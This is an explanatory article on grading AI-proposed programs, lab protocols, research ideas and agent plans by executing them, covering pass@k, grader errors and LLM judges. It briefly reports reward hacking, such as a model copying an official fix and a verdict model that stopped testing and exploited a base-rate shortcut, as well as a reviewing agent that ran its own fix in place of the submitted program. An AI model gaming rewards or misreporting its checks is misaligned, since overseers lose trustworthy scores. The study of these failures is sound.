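# Grading AI-Proposed Procedures by Executing Them

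## What does it mean to grade a procedure by executing it?

Execution-based grading means carrying out a proposed procedure, measuring the result and comparing the measurement with a criterion fixed beforehand. A procedure is any sequence of steps meant to bring about a stated result, such as a computer program, a laboratory protocol, an experiment or a plan for a robot. AI systems now write all of these, usually as part of a description that sets out the steps and often includes an argument that they will work. The main alternative to execution is for a person or a second AI model to judge the procedure by reading its description. Developers use both methods to compare AI systems on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and to produce the reward signal that trains them.

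A small programming task shows the difference. The function must take two lists of numbers and return the values they share, without duplicates and in ascending order. Here are two proposals:

```python
def common_a(x, y):
    return sorted(set(x) & set(y))

def common_b(x, y):
    return list(set(sorted(v for v in x if v in y)))
```

Suppose each function comes with an explanation. For `common_a`, the explanation is that sets remove the duplicates and sorting comes last. For `common_b`, it is that the function keeps the shared values, sorts them, and then removes duplicates with a set. Both explanations cover every requirement. Given [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], both functions return [2, 3, 4]. Given [6, 8, 1] as both lists, `common_a` returns [1, 6, 8] but `common_b` returns [8, 1, 6], because a Python set does not keep its members in sorted order. In a small set, the standard interpreter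 orders small whole numbers by their remainder after division by eight, so 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in sequence, while 8, with remainder zero, comes first. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports this mistake in a ChatGPT answer that had passed the original tests for this problem.

A judge is a person or model that grades a description without running the procedure, often using a rubric, which is a written list of requirements. Here the rubric might list "removes duplicates" and "sorts the values", and a hurried judge could mark both as met for either function. The judge would make a false acceptance by passing `common_b`, which does not do the job, and a false rejection by failing `common_a`, perhaps because one line looks too short to be complete.

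Execution checks also make both errors. The faulty function passed the original tests because none of their inputs triggered the fault. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes tests, rubrics and trained reward models alike as "proxies for intent, never the intent itself".

### The chain from proposal to score

Between the text of a proposal and its grade lie several steps, and each can go wrong separately.

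| Link | The list function | A DNA test on laboratory robots |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The model's answer | Steps in English, with volumes and temperatures |
| Translation | Cutting the code out of the answer | A file of robot commands |
| Executor | The Python interpreter | Pipetting robot, plate sealer, heating block |
| Measurement | The list that comes back | Fluorescence in each well |
| Criterion | Equals [1, 6, 8] | Signal where there is DNA, none in the control wells |
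| Score | Share of problems passed | Share of runs passed |

A proposal may be too incomplete to run. Model-written protocols often leave out reagent volumes, concentrations or incubation times, according to *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that turns English protocols into work for laboratory robots. Sometimes the task itself leaves out information the model needs. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, does not tell the model which function name its tests will call. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) supplied the names in a separate run of a small Qwen model. The estimated chance of at least one passing answer in 128 attempts rose from 12.45% to 79.38%, which suggests that most of the earlier failures were due to wrong function names.

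Translation adds errors of its own. In *PRISM*, the instruction "seal the plate" becomes a series of commands: fetch the plate, carry it to the sealer, operate the sealer. Some machines must also open before they can take a plate, and one command out of order makes the whole sequence impossible. Code needs less translation, but it still needs some. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that several models wrote otherwise working functions containing stray Unicode characters, which Python rejected. The evaluators removed the characters before running the tests. That is fair for testing whether the model can program, but less fair for testing whether a user could paste the answer and run it.

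The executor can substantially affect the grade. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different limits on computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict limits. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, which fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. Above roughly three times the recommended allowance, the extra memory also let the model succeed with more memory-intensive methods, such as installing large software packages for a statistics problem that a leaner program could solve. An executor can also be broken before the model uses it. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes starting up all 14,601 of its task environments before training. In one collection, 6.9% were marked invalid, most of them because the environment failed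 the check on its own starting state.

Someone then has to measure the right thing. A booking agent may report that the flight is booked, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. A program can also exit normally before any test has run, so Fetanat counts a pass only if a success token appears after testing. Results can be even harder to check with laboratory robots. The Opentrons OT-2, a cheap pipetting robot common in university laboratories, has no sensor for whether liquid entered the tip. Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) added a camera in *AEGIS*. In its default setting, the system detected a missing tip in all five trials. It detected a partial dispense in three of five trials for each colour of dye, but in none of the trials with water.

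Grading criteria can also contain mundane errors. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published computations. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After the faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive software framework, it scored 95%. The evaluation organisation METR found that several tasks in its own benchmark instructed the agent to reach a stated threshold, while the grader required it to exceed that threshold, so models that followed the instruction lost marks.

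The last link, the score, is usually an average over many tasks, and it varies more between runs than one might expect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. A score computed from one run per task moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and developers often report improvements of that size.

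Evaluators can test a check before trusting it by confirming that it passes a reference solution they already know is correct. The Qwen team also requires each test script to fail on the unrepaired software and pass on the repaired version. These trials expose broken environments and criteria that no solution can meet. They don't establish that the tests match the task's instructions, a gap the team acknowledges and tries to close with a separate review of each task.

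### Levels of execution

Saying that a procedure "runs" can mean that it parses, passes a dry run, works in a simulator, works once in reality, or works again when others carry it out. Each of these tests is more realistic than the one before and takes more resources, sometimes far more.

Parsing means only that the text obeys the grammar of its language, but it is still worth checking, and Python can do so instantly without running the code. Fetanat studied two further-trained versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, one rewarded during training by test results and the other by a judge's verdicts. In a repeat evaluation on 421 problems, 63% and 67% of their answers did not parse, mostly because of mismatched closing brackets. A larger Qwen model from 2024, acting as judge, approved 60.56% of the unparseable answers from the judge-rewarded version. None of the 70,239 unparseable answers from all the models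 in that evaluation passed the tests.

In a dry run, software steps through the commands and checks that each is legal, without moving any hardware. Makers of laboratory robots supply tools for this, which catch coding errors but don't check the biology. If a protocol uses the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for the control well that must contain no DNA, it will pass the dry run and the robot will execute it, but the data will be worthless. Setty and colleagues took eleven protocols from the manufacturer's tutorials and library as examples of correct ones, but two contained a real tip-reuse error.

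Simulators model some of the physical world as well. *PRISM* uses a digital twin, a virtual copy of the laboratory that can reveal a misplaced plate or a colliding arm before anything breaks. The copy models how robots and plates move but not what happens to liquid inside the pipette tip, so success there is evidence about logistics but little evidence about chemistry. Hsu and colleagues also ran one of their two test protocols, a DNA amplification, on real robots. They validated the other, a cell-staining method, only by computer.

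Even a real run that produces good data may depend on a particular machine or on luck, so repeating it elsewhere gives stronger evidence. In Fetanat's study, only 0.42% of the answers from each of the two trained models failed to parse in the original evaluation. When the released models ran again on different hardware, the failure rate rose to over 60%, while the base model's rate barely changed (0.39%, then 0.40%). The original records did not include enough about the model files and settings to identify the cause.

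How often people use these more demanding checks depends on how much time and effort they take. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the more easily AI learns it. He lists what helps: agreement on what a good solution is, a check that takes seconds, many checks at once, little noise, and a graded score. A Sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check, whereas anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence but finding out whether it helps takes years. Unit tests, which compare a piece of code's output with the expected result, are fast and easy to run in large numbers, while laboratory runs are slow and hard to scale. The Qwen team doubts that even software will stay easy to check. It argues that coding agents now produce elaborate solutions so readily that reliable checking has become the harder part of the work. The two positions are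 compatible if Wei is read as describing tasks with a complete specification, which much everyday software lacks.

### From textual similarity to HumanEval

Researchers used to grade generated code without running it, usually with BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference text and deducts points if the output is too short. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) describes its wide use for generated code. *CodeBLEU* (2020) adapted BLEU to programs, and its version tracked human ratings more closely than plain BLEU on three tasks. Neither measure runs the code. Two correct programs can share few words, and `common_a` and `common_b` use nearly the same words, but only one of them works.

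Test-based grading existed by then. *SPoC* (2019) included test cases for each of its 18,356 short C++ programs. HumanEval made the practice standard. Chen, Tworek and colleagues released it with OpenAI's Codex model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing exercises. They ran the answers in a sandbox, which isolates untrusted code from the host machine and the network. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and GPT-3 solved none. The BLEU scores of Codex's right and wrong programs overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher.

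HumanEval is now so easy that it no longer separates the leading systems. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) report in *Vibe Coding* that frontier models score 95% or above, and they attribute most of the remaining errors to faults in the problems. Newer benchmarks test repairs to whole software projects, but they still grade by running the result.

They also keep HumanEval's way of counting attempts. A model gives different answers on different tries, so Chen and colleagues reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, an evaluator collects n answers to a problem, counts the c correct ones, and computes

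pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of choices that contain only wrong answers. With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 2, there are C(7, 2) = 21 pairs of wrong answers among C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs, so pass@2 = 1 − 21/45 ≈ 0.53. The benchmark's score is the average over problems. It is tempting to take the 30% success rate and compute 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 instead, but that shortcut is biased and comes out low.

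The pass@k formula assumes n independent attempts. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn against counting the unit tests of a single attempt as separate attempts. A program that passes four of its ten tests is wrong, but counting those tests as attempts (n = 10, c = 4) gives it a pass@5 of 0.976. The paper's evidence is mostly synthetic, so it does not show how common this error is.

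A large k also inflates the score when the grader is lenient, because one mistaken approval is enough for a pass. In Fetanat's repeat evaluation, the judge-rewarded model scored 96.44% at k = 128 when graded by the judge and 28.27% when graded by the tests, though the missing function names in MBPP lower the second figure. Pass@k also relies on someone being able to pick out the good answer afterwards. For an agent that gets one chance with each customer, Anthropic recommends pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets through three tasks in a row only about 42% of the time.

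### From grade to training signal

Reinforcement learning uses grades to change the model. In the common form, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem and a grader scores each one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Scores that come from running the answers are called an execution reward. *RLEF*, presented in 2025, describes a version with several rounds, in which the model submits code, sees which of a few public tests failed, and tries again. The reward depends on the final code's results on a larger private set of tests.

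Grading errors do more damage in training than on a leaderboard, because the model becomes more likely to repeat wrong answers that were accepted and to avoid right ones that were rejected. Training can also lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing the task, for instance by finding the official fix online and copying it.

An ordinary shortcut can spoil a training run. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a model to decide whether programs were correct and gave it a sandbox for testing them. In one diagnostic run, the reward depended only on the final verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, "wrong" was usually a safe answer. The model largely stopped testing, and its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to below one. The training reward rose, but accuracy on validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%. The researchers changed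 the reward so that a correct verdict of "wrong" earned little unless the model also supplied an input on which the program demonstrably failed.

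## How much do plans that read well lose when they are carried out?

Carrying out a research proposal can take months, so people usually judge it from its description. To measure what such judgements miss, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited researchers to carry out 43 proposals that experts had already scored from their written descriptions. Expert reviewers then scored the finished projects.

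The proposals came from the group's earlier study, in which experts rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The experts gave the AI ideas higher scores. All the ideas were about prompting language models, so one person could test each within three months. The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the scores may not hold for current systems.

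### The same ideas before and after execution

Each of the 43 researchers chose preferred topics from a list of seven and received a random idea on one of those topics. Twenty-four got an AI idea and 19 got a human one, and none knew which kind they had. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project and submitted their code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews, four or five for most projects. The study's hypotheses were registered in advance.

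The reviewers used 1-to-10 scales close to those of the earlier study. "Effectiveness" necessarily changed its meaning: before execution it was how well the reviewer expected the method to work, and afterwards how well it had worked compared with established methods. These are the averages when each idea counts once:

| Measure | AI ideas, before → after | Change | Human ideas, before → after | Change | p-value for the difference in change |
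|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 0.004 |

On the effectiveness scale used after execution, a 6 means noticeable improvements on some datasets, a 5 means mixed results, and a 3 means performance roughly level with existing methods. The AI ideas were therefore expected to succeed modestly, but their results fell between mixed and no improvement.

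On all four measures, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more after execution than the human ideas' scores did. The human ideas then had the higher average on every measure, but with each idea counted once, none of those differences was significant (p-values from 0.175 to 0.586). When Si and colleagues counted every review separately, the human lead became significant on everything except novelty, but that calculation wrongly treats several reviews of one project as independent evidence. The AI ideas lost the lead they had on paper, but the study does not show that they were worse than the human ones. Neither group did well, since even a 4 on the overall scale means rejection from a major conference.

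The human ideas also help separate the effect of execution from a change in reviewing standards. Their overall score fell by 0.63, so perhaps a third of the AI ideas' drop in that score came from reviewers judging finished papers more harshly than proposals.

Scores on paper also poorly predicted which individual ideas would do well. For AI ideas, the correlation between scores before and after execution was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.09 for the overall score and −0.32 for excitement, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For human ideas, the four correlations were between −0.08 and 0.21. With so few ideas, the −0.32 for excitement could easily be due to chance.

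Noise in the original ratings probably explains some of this. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, point out that the experts in the earlier study agreed on only 56.1% of rankings, compared with 66.0% and 71.9% for reviewers of complete papers at two AI conferences. Ratings can't predict much when experts agree so little. But random errors mostly cancel out in an average, so they don't explain the AI ideas' drop of nearly two points well.

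### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Reviewers of the proposals often scored them assuming the method would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After the ideas were carried out, almost all reviewers discussed the actual results. One reviewer gave an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low overall score because it barely improved on a basic prompt asking for empathy, which would have been hard to know from the proposal.

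Other weaknesses were easier to foresee. Reviewers of the finished projects complained of unusual metrics, comparisons with only the simplest existing methods, missing analysis and heavy computing requirements. Reviewers of the proposals had mostly overlooked these problems, although a careful reader could have found some of them in the experiment plan. The drop therefore reflects both problems that nobody could have found in the text and problems that reviewers missed, and we can't tell from the study how much each contributed.

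The fall in novelty scores is odd, since running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new. Across the projects, changes in the novelty score closely tracked changes in the overall score (a correlation of 0.81), so disappointing results may have influenced the other ratings. A finished paper may also make similarities to earlier work easier to see. Either way, the second round of scores was still human judgement, because the reviewers saw measured results but did not apply a criterion fixed beforehand, as an execution check would.

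Li and Chen ran a smaller comparison with an AI judge, starting from early versions of 26 research ideas. For each idea, the judge compared a quick, untested AI rewrite with the version the authors went on to carry out, which had its results removed. The judge preferred the authors' version overall in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 10, so its preference did little to show which version had been carried out. In the other three pairs, its answer depended on the order of presentation. It favoured the authors' version on novelty (19 to 3) and the rewrite on feasibility (16 to 8), though the latter difference was not statistically significant. The rewrites were longer, which may have helped them, and an idea isn't necessarily better because someone carried it out.

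### Was the plan at fault, or the executor?

Poor execution could also have caused the scores to fall. Si and colleagues asked the reviewers to rate how faithfully each project followed the original idea. AI ideas averaged 6.42 out of 10 and human ideas 6.48, where a 6 means that the core idea is intact but some details have changed noticeably. Code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 for both. The executors of AI ideas spent less time than the executors of human ideas, 94 hours against 113, but reported knowing their topics somewhat better.

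The executors had to log every change they wanted to make, and they could change the experiments but not the core method. They logged an average of 3.1 changes per AI idea and 2.9 per human idea. Some of these changes fixed faults in the plan itself. One AI idea relied on a dataset that does not exist, and another relied on two datasets that lacked the social information its experiment needed.

In the most consequential change, the executors of six AI ideas replaced the proposed human evaluation of outputs with automatic grading to save time and money. No human idea needed this change. In one case, a reviewer of the proposal had singled out the planned work with native speakers as a possible major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised its absence. The result held without these six ideas, with an average drop in effectiveness of 1.92 instead of 1.88.

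Taken together, this is fairly good evidence that worse execution did not cause the AI ideas' larger drop. It is weaker evidence about any single idea, because an executor can be faithful to a vague plan in several ways. In *IdeaAMBIG*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call a plan ready to implement when a competent person can build a faithful first version without unsupported assumptions about the core method. A plan is not ready if two competent people could build materially different methods from it and nothing in the text favours either. They looked for such gaps in the 24 AI proposals from the execution study without seeing the finished work, then checked whether the executor had later settled the same question. In seven of the 24, the executor had, so those results partly reflect decisions that were not in the plan. They did not report a matching figure for the human proposals.

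Current models rarely spot these gaps. Ma and colleagues tested 13 models on plans with one known gap each, taken from cases where someone had got stuck reproducing published work. The best model scored 9.6% at identifying the gap, partly because the scoring also required it to put the gap in the right category. On a related measure, dropping that requirement raised the same model's accuracy from 16.0% to 40.5%. When told what the gap was, the model proposed a suitable fix about 81% of the time.

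Another way to separate the effect of the plan from that of the executor is to give every planner the same executor. This used to take a lot of labor (the 43 projects took some 4,400 hours), but AI systems can now do much of it, and the group behind the execution study has since built an automated executor. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers. Two other instances of current models served as executors for all of them, without knowing which model had proposed each experiment. They produced a result for 412 experiments, and three AI auditors then checked whether each one was valid and faithful to the proposal.

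The auditors and a separate pair of novelty judges rated 194 of the 415 as sound, valuable and new. Most of the rest repeated earlier work or had little research value, so failed execution was rarely the problem. Because the planners shared executors, differences between them are easier to interpret. Experiments from the smaller GPT-6 Luna were sound about as often as those from GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 38% of Luna's sound experiments produced informative evidence, against 74% of Sol's. Kanke included no human proposals and no comparable ratings from before execution, so we can't tell from these results whether the gap from 2025 has narrowed.

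A proposal can also fail because of the threshold its author chose. In Kanke's study, four of the proposals tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All three reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. The three proposals that required a difference of 5 percentage points passed, but the fourth required 8 and failed.

### When agents do not follow their own plans

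An AI agent often carries out a plan it wrote itself. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) found that such an agent can still be a careless executor. The study tested three recent models on simulated household chores (ALFWorld), web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). Each model wrote a plan, then worked one action at a time, seeing each result before choosing the next action. The plan stayed in view, but nothing forced the model to follow it. A program then checked whether every step it could match to an action appeared in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

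On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, the models followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. On WebArena, they did so in 42% to 68%. The models followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. These rates are rough, because it isn't always clear whether a run followed its plan. Two people who judged the same 100 runs agreed on 71 of them, and the program's judgments matched each person's about as weakly as the two people's matched each other.

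In one published run, the plan was to find a tomato, heat it in the microwave and put it in the garbage can. The agent found the tomato and put it in the microwave, but spent the rest of the recorded run opening, closing and examining things, and never went to the garbage can. A grader who saw only the final state would count this failure against the plan, even though the agent never carried out the plan's last steps. Similarly, if an agent abandons its plan and solves the task anyway, its success is not evidence that the plan was good.

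How good a plan looked had little to do with whether the task succeeded. Oota and colleagues had an AI judge score the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the results of carrying them out. DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of the tasks with the ordinary loop, where its plans averaged 2.84, and 91% with a different executor, where they averaged 2.53. Within each setting, the correlation between a plan's score and success was at most 0.18. Most of the average scores were above 2.4, though, so the judge's scoring may have been too lenient to separate good plans from bad ones.

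The team also built executors that make the agent work through the structure of its plan. With the best of these, DeepSeek-V4 completed 92% of the ALFWorld tasks instead of 48%, and 44% of the SWE-bench repairs instead of 36%. The best executor on ALFWorld tries up to four plans, each from a fresh start, and keeps the attempt that a judge rates highest. Following a plan does not explain the whole gain, since an executor that followed one plan without revising it reached only 56%. Extra attempts do not fully explain it either, since the models were still 12 to 38 percentage points behind when the same judge chose among three ordinary runs. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 did no better with the best plan-enforcing executor than with no plan at all.

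Departing from a plan can even be sensible. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four older models. The standard instructions were to find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. They scored each run as

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

where coverage is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out, order is the share that it began in the right sequence, and fidelity falls when it adds phases of its own. An agent that reproduces the bug before looking through the code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

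Only two of the four models complied with the plan significantly more in successful runs than in failed ones. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so its failed runs were, if anything, more compliant. Removing the plan lowered the success rates of all four models, and reminding them of the plan every five steps raised those rates. Yet each model solved a few problems only when it had no plan. With the plan, the model wrote a test meant to reproduce the bug, as instructed, but the test was wrong and the model kept changing its patch without ever passing. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though Liu and colleagues warn that this may be because it had seen the solution in training.

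## How well can a reader tell what will work without running it?

The experts who scored research proposals before anyone carried them out could barely tell which would do well. Readers do far better with short programs. Current models catch about 99% of the bugs in a short function by reading it, while the best forecaster of machine-learning experiments accounts for only about half of the variation in their results. Much of the difference is that a short function's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of the language, which a reader can see, while the result of a training run also depends on the data, the hardware and chance.

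### Short programs

This function is supposed to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)
```

Claude Haiku rejected the function. The model traced gcd(35, 21) to gcd(14, 21) and pointed out that the next call would have the same arguments, so the function would never finish. It proposed `gcd(b, a % b)` for the last line, which gives the right answer, 7.

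*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeats an earlier study by Jin and Chen, which found that models reject many correct programs, and reject more when they also have to explain and fix the fault. Farrag gave 1,036 short Python and Java programs, 612 of them buggy, to six models from six vendors, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Every model judged every program under each prompt.

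| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs accepted | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Correct programs rejected (labels from tests) | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Correct programs rejected (corrected labels) | 3.7% | 5.9% |

False rejection has two rows because many of the rejected "correct" programs were actually wrong. Farrag first kept only the programs whose label agreed with the strongest public tests, then looked for inputs on which the supposedly correct ones failed. This exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed, often on inputs the tests had never tried, such as very large or negative numbers. In one batch of 39 newly discovered defects, a model that rejected the program had already identified 29, so reading caught faults that the execution check had missed.

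The corrected rates may be slightly too low, since Farrag searched mainly among the rejected programs. The rates also depend on whether programs that fail only on inputs at a numeric limit count as correct. If they do, false rejection is 5.0% for a verdict alone and 8.7% with an explanation and fix.

Farrag also found a basic error in the test code that Jin and Chen had released. For the MBPP problems, each test had this form:

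```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(35, 21) == 7
```

Python runs the assertion only when something calls `check`, and nothing did, so every function that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. Once Farrag ran the assertions, none of the buggy functions passed, while 507 of the 533 reference solutions still did. Those 533 entries covered only 91 different tasks, so one faulty reference solution could count against a model several times.

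These errors don't explain most of the difference between the two studies. When Farrag scored the new reviews in the original way, the models rejected 14.9% of supposedly correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 20.3% when also asked for an explanation and fix. The averages in the original study were 41.9% and 60.7%. Better models are a likely reason, but the sampling settings and how the models were accessed also changed.

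Whether the explanation and fix are worth the extra false rejections depends on who uses the review. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time. Suppose 10 of 100 submitted programs are buggy. At the corrected rates, each prompt catches about 9.9 of them. The verdict-only prompt also rejects 3.3 correct programs and the longer prompt 5.3, but the longer prompt supplies 9.2 fixes that pass. About a third of the longer prompt's rejections (5.3 of 15.2) are wrong, even though it rejects under 6% of correct programs, because correct programs outnumber buggy ones nine to one. A developer who applies the proposed fixes also risks breaking correct programs. Of 121 fixes to programs that still counted as correct after the corrections, 35 failed the tests or did not run.

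### Does it help to show the reader some results?

Farrag also tested a mix of reading and running. Before the model reviewed a program, Farrag ran the program on the examples in the task description and showed the model each returned value next to the expected one. With labels from the tests, this lowered false rejection by 1.5 percentage points and false acceptance by 0.5 points. With the corrected labels, false rejection fell by only 0.4 points, and the 95% interval extended from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 0.5.

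The effect may be small because a model can already work through simple examples by reading. The disagreements often involved inputs that the examples left out, such as fractional arguments, non-English characters or lists with repeated values.

A reviewer that could run code rarely ran the program it was reviewing. In a smaller comparison, OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed 300 programs and had permission to run Python. It used commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs, but it rejected 18.2% of those labelled correct, compared with an average of 8.8% for the six models without tools. The agent used a different model from those six, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running code.

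Jin and Chen had proposed using execution more usefully, to test the reviewer's objection. Their filter runs the submitted program and the proposed fix on the same tests and on newly generated inputs. If the two behave identically, or the fix fails where the original works, the filter overturns the rejection. In Farrag's study, the filter cut false rejection of Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6% and raised false acceptance from 0.8% to 1.2%, judged by the labels from the tests.

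The filter also showed how often the reviewers' objections were justified. In 82 cases, it upheld the rejection of a supposedly correct program because the fix gave a different output on some input. The task description allowed that input in 64 of those cases. Among the 64, the description supported the fix's output in 57 and the original program's in two.

### Circuit designs

Reviewing circuit designs requires similar reasoning, but the reviewer must also account for timing. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. One module in each pair passed its simulation tests and the other failed. Most of the failing modules contained real mistakes made by code-writing models. The reviewing model saw the specification and only one module, and had to judge whether that module was correct.

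Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. Their false rejection rates varied far more, from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. The very high rates came mostly from older models, but GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9% of the correct modules. The models misapplied Verilog's rules, objected to legal constructs, or invented requirements that weren't in the specification, such as a particular reset style.

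A low rate of missed faults can be misleading, because a judge that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every fault. Mahmud checked for this by having other models grade the judges' explanations, and a person reviewed every explanation those models labelled false. Overall, 94% of the correct detections named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, marked 74% of the faulty modules as faulty and correctly explained only 41%.

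For some models, accuracy depended heavily on whether the verdict or the reason came first. The standard format put the verdict first, and in 15 responses the model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one. Gemma 4, for instance, accepted a module and then explained that the module computed the wrong logical operation. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points for the three models that Mahmud studied in detail. Telling them to trace the logic step by step helped only if they did so before the verdict.

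Asking the same model repeatedly did not help. Mahmud took five answers from each of three models, and 93% to 94% of the modules received the same verdict all five times. The models made consistent mistakes, which a majority vote cannot remove.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the kind of bug. On 42 designs, Mahmud compared real mistakes by models with artificial ones made by changing a single operator or value. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real mistakes but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, perhaps because a model's mistake sits inside code that otherwise looks right. Farrag's buggy programs contain planted defects too, so the 1% false acceptance rate may be too low for mistakes that models make themselves.

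Running the circuits produced some wrong labels here as well. Six of the modules originally labeled faulty were logically equivalent to the correct ones and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. They accounted for half of all the apparent misses before Mahmud removed them.

### Cues that don't affect whether code works

A reader's judgment can also depend on who wrote the code or how it is presented. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compared eight older models' verdicts on human-written and model-written functions with test results. According to Farrag's summary of the study, the models underestimated the correctness of the human-written code. A bias like this could inflate the false rejection rate on any benchmark where people wrote the correct versions and models wrote the faulty ones.

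In the same study, GPT-4-turbo was the best of eight code judges, yet it passed 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the right ones. Judges have improved since then, but better models may not account for all of the improvement. Some of the Java functions were not self-contained, which made them harder to judge than Farrag's in that respect.

Evaluators often ask a judge to compare two pieces of code, and the wording of the request can change which one it chooses. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, kept the code the same and added cues to the prompt, such as a hint of authority or a distraction. With the distraction, one GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between sets of unit tests fell from 77.46% to 62.51%. Running the two candidates would have given the same result under either prompt.

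### Machine-learning experiments

A reader may understand every line of code in a proposed machine-learning experiment and still not know whether it will improve the results. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, measured how well current models can forecast this. They used eight past Kaggle competitions, which are public data-science contests with a numerical score. Three models proposed 288 changes to working solutions and carried them out. The researchers prompted the models for improvements in half of the cases and for plausible changes that would worsen the score in the other half, so that the outcomes would include both gains and losses.

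Five models then forecast the new score for each idea. Their input was the task, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the exact code changes. After exclusions, 269 ideas remained. Bansal and colleagues expressed each score change in units of σ, the standard deviation of the actual score changes on that task, and fitted a line to the forecast changes against the actual ones.

| Forecaster | R² | Right direction | Slope |
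|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

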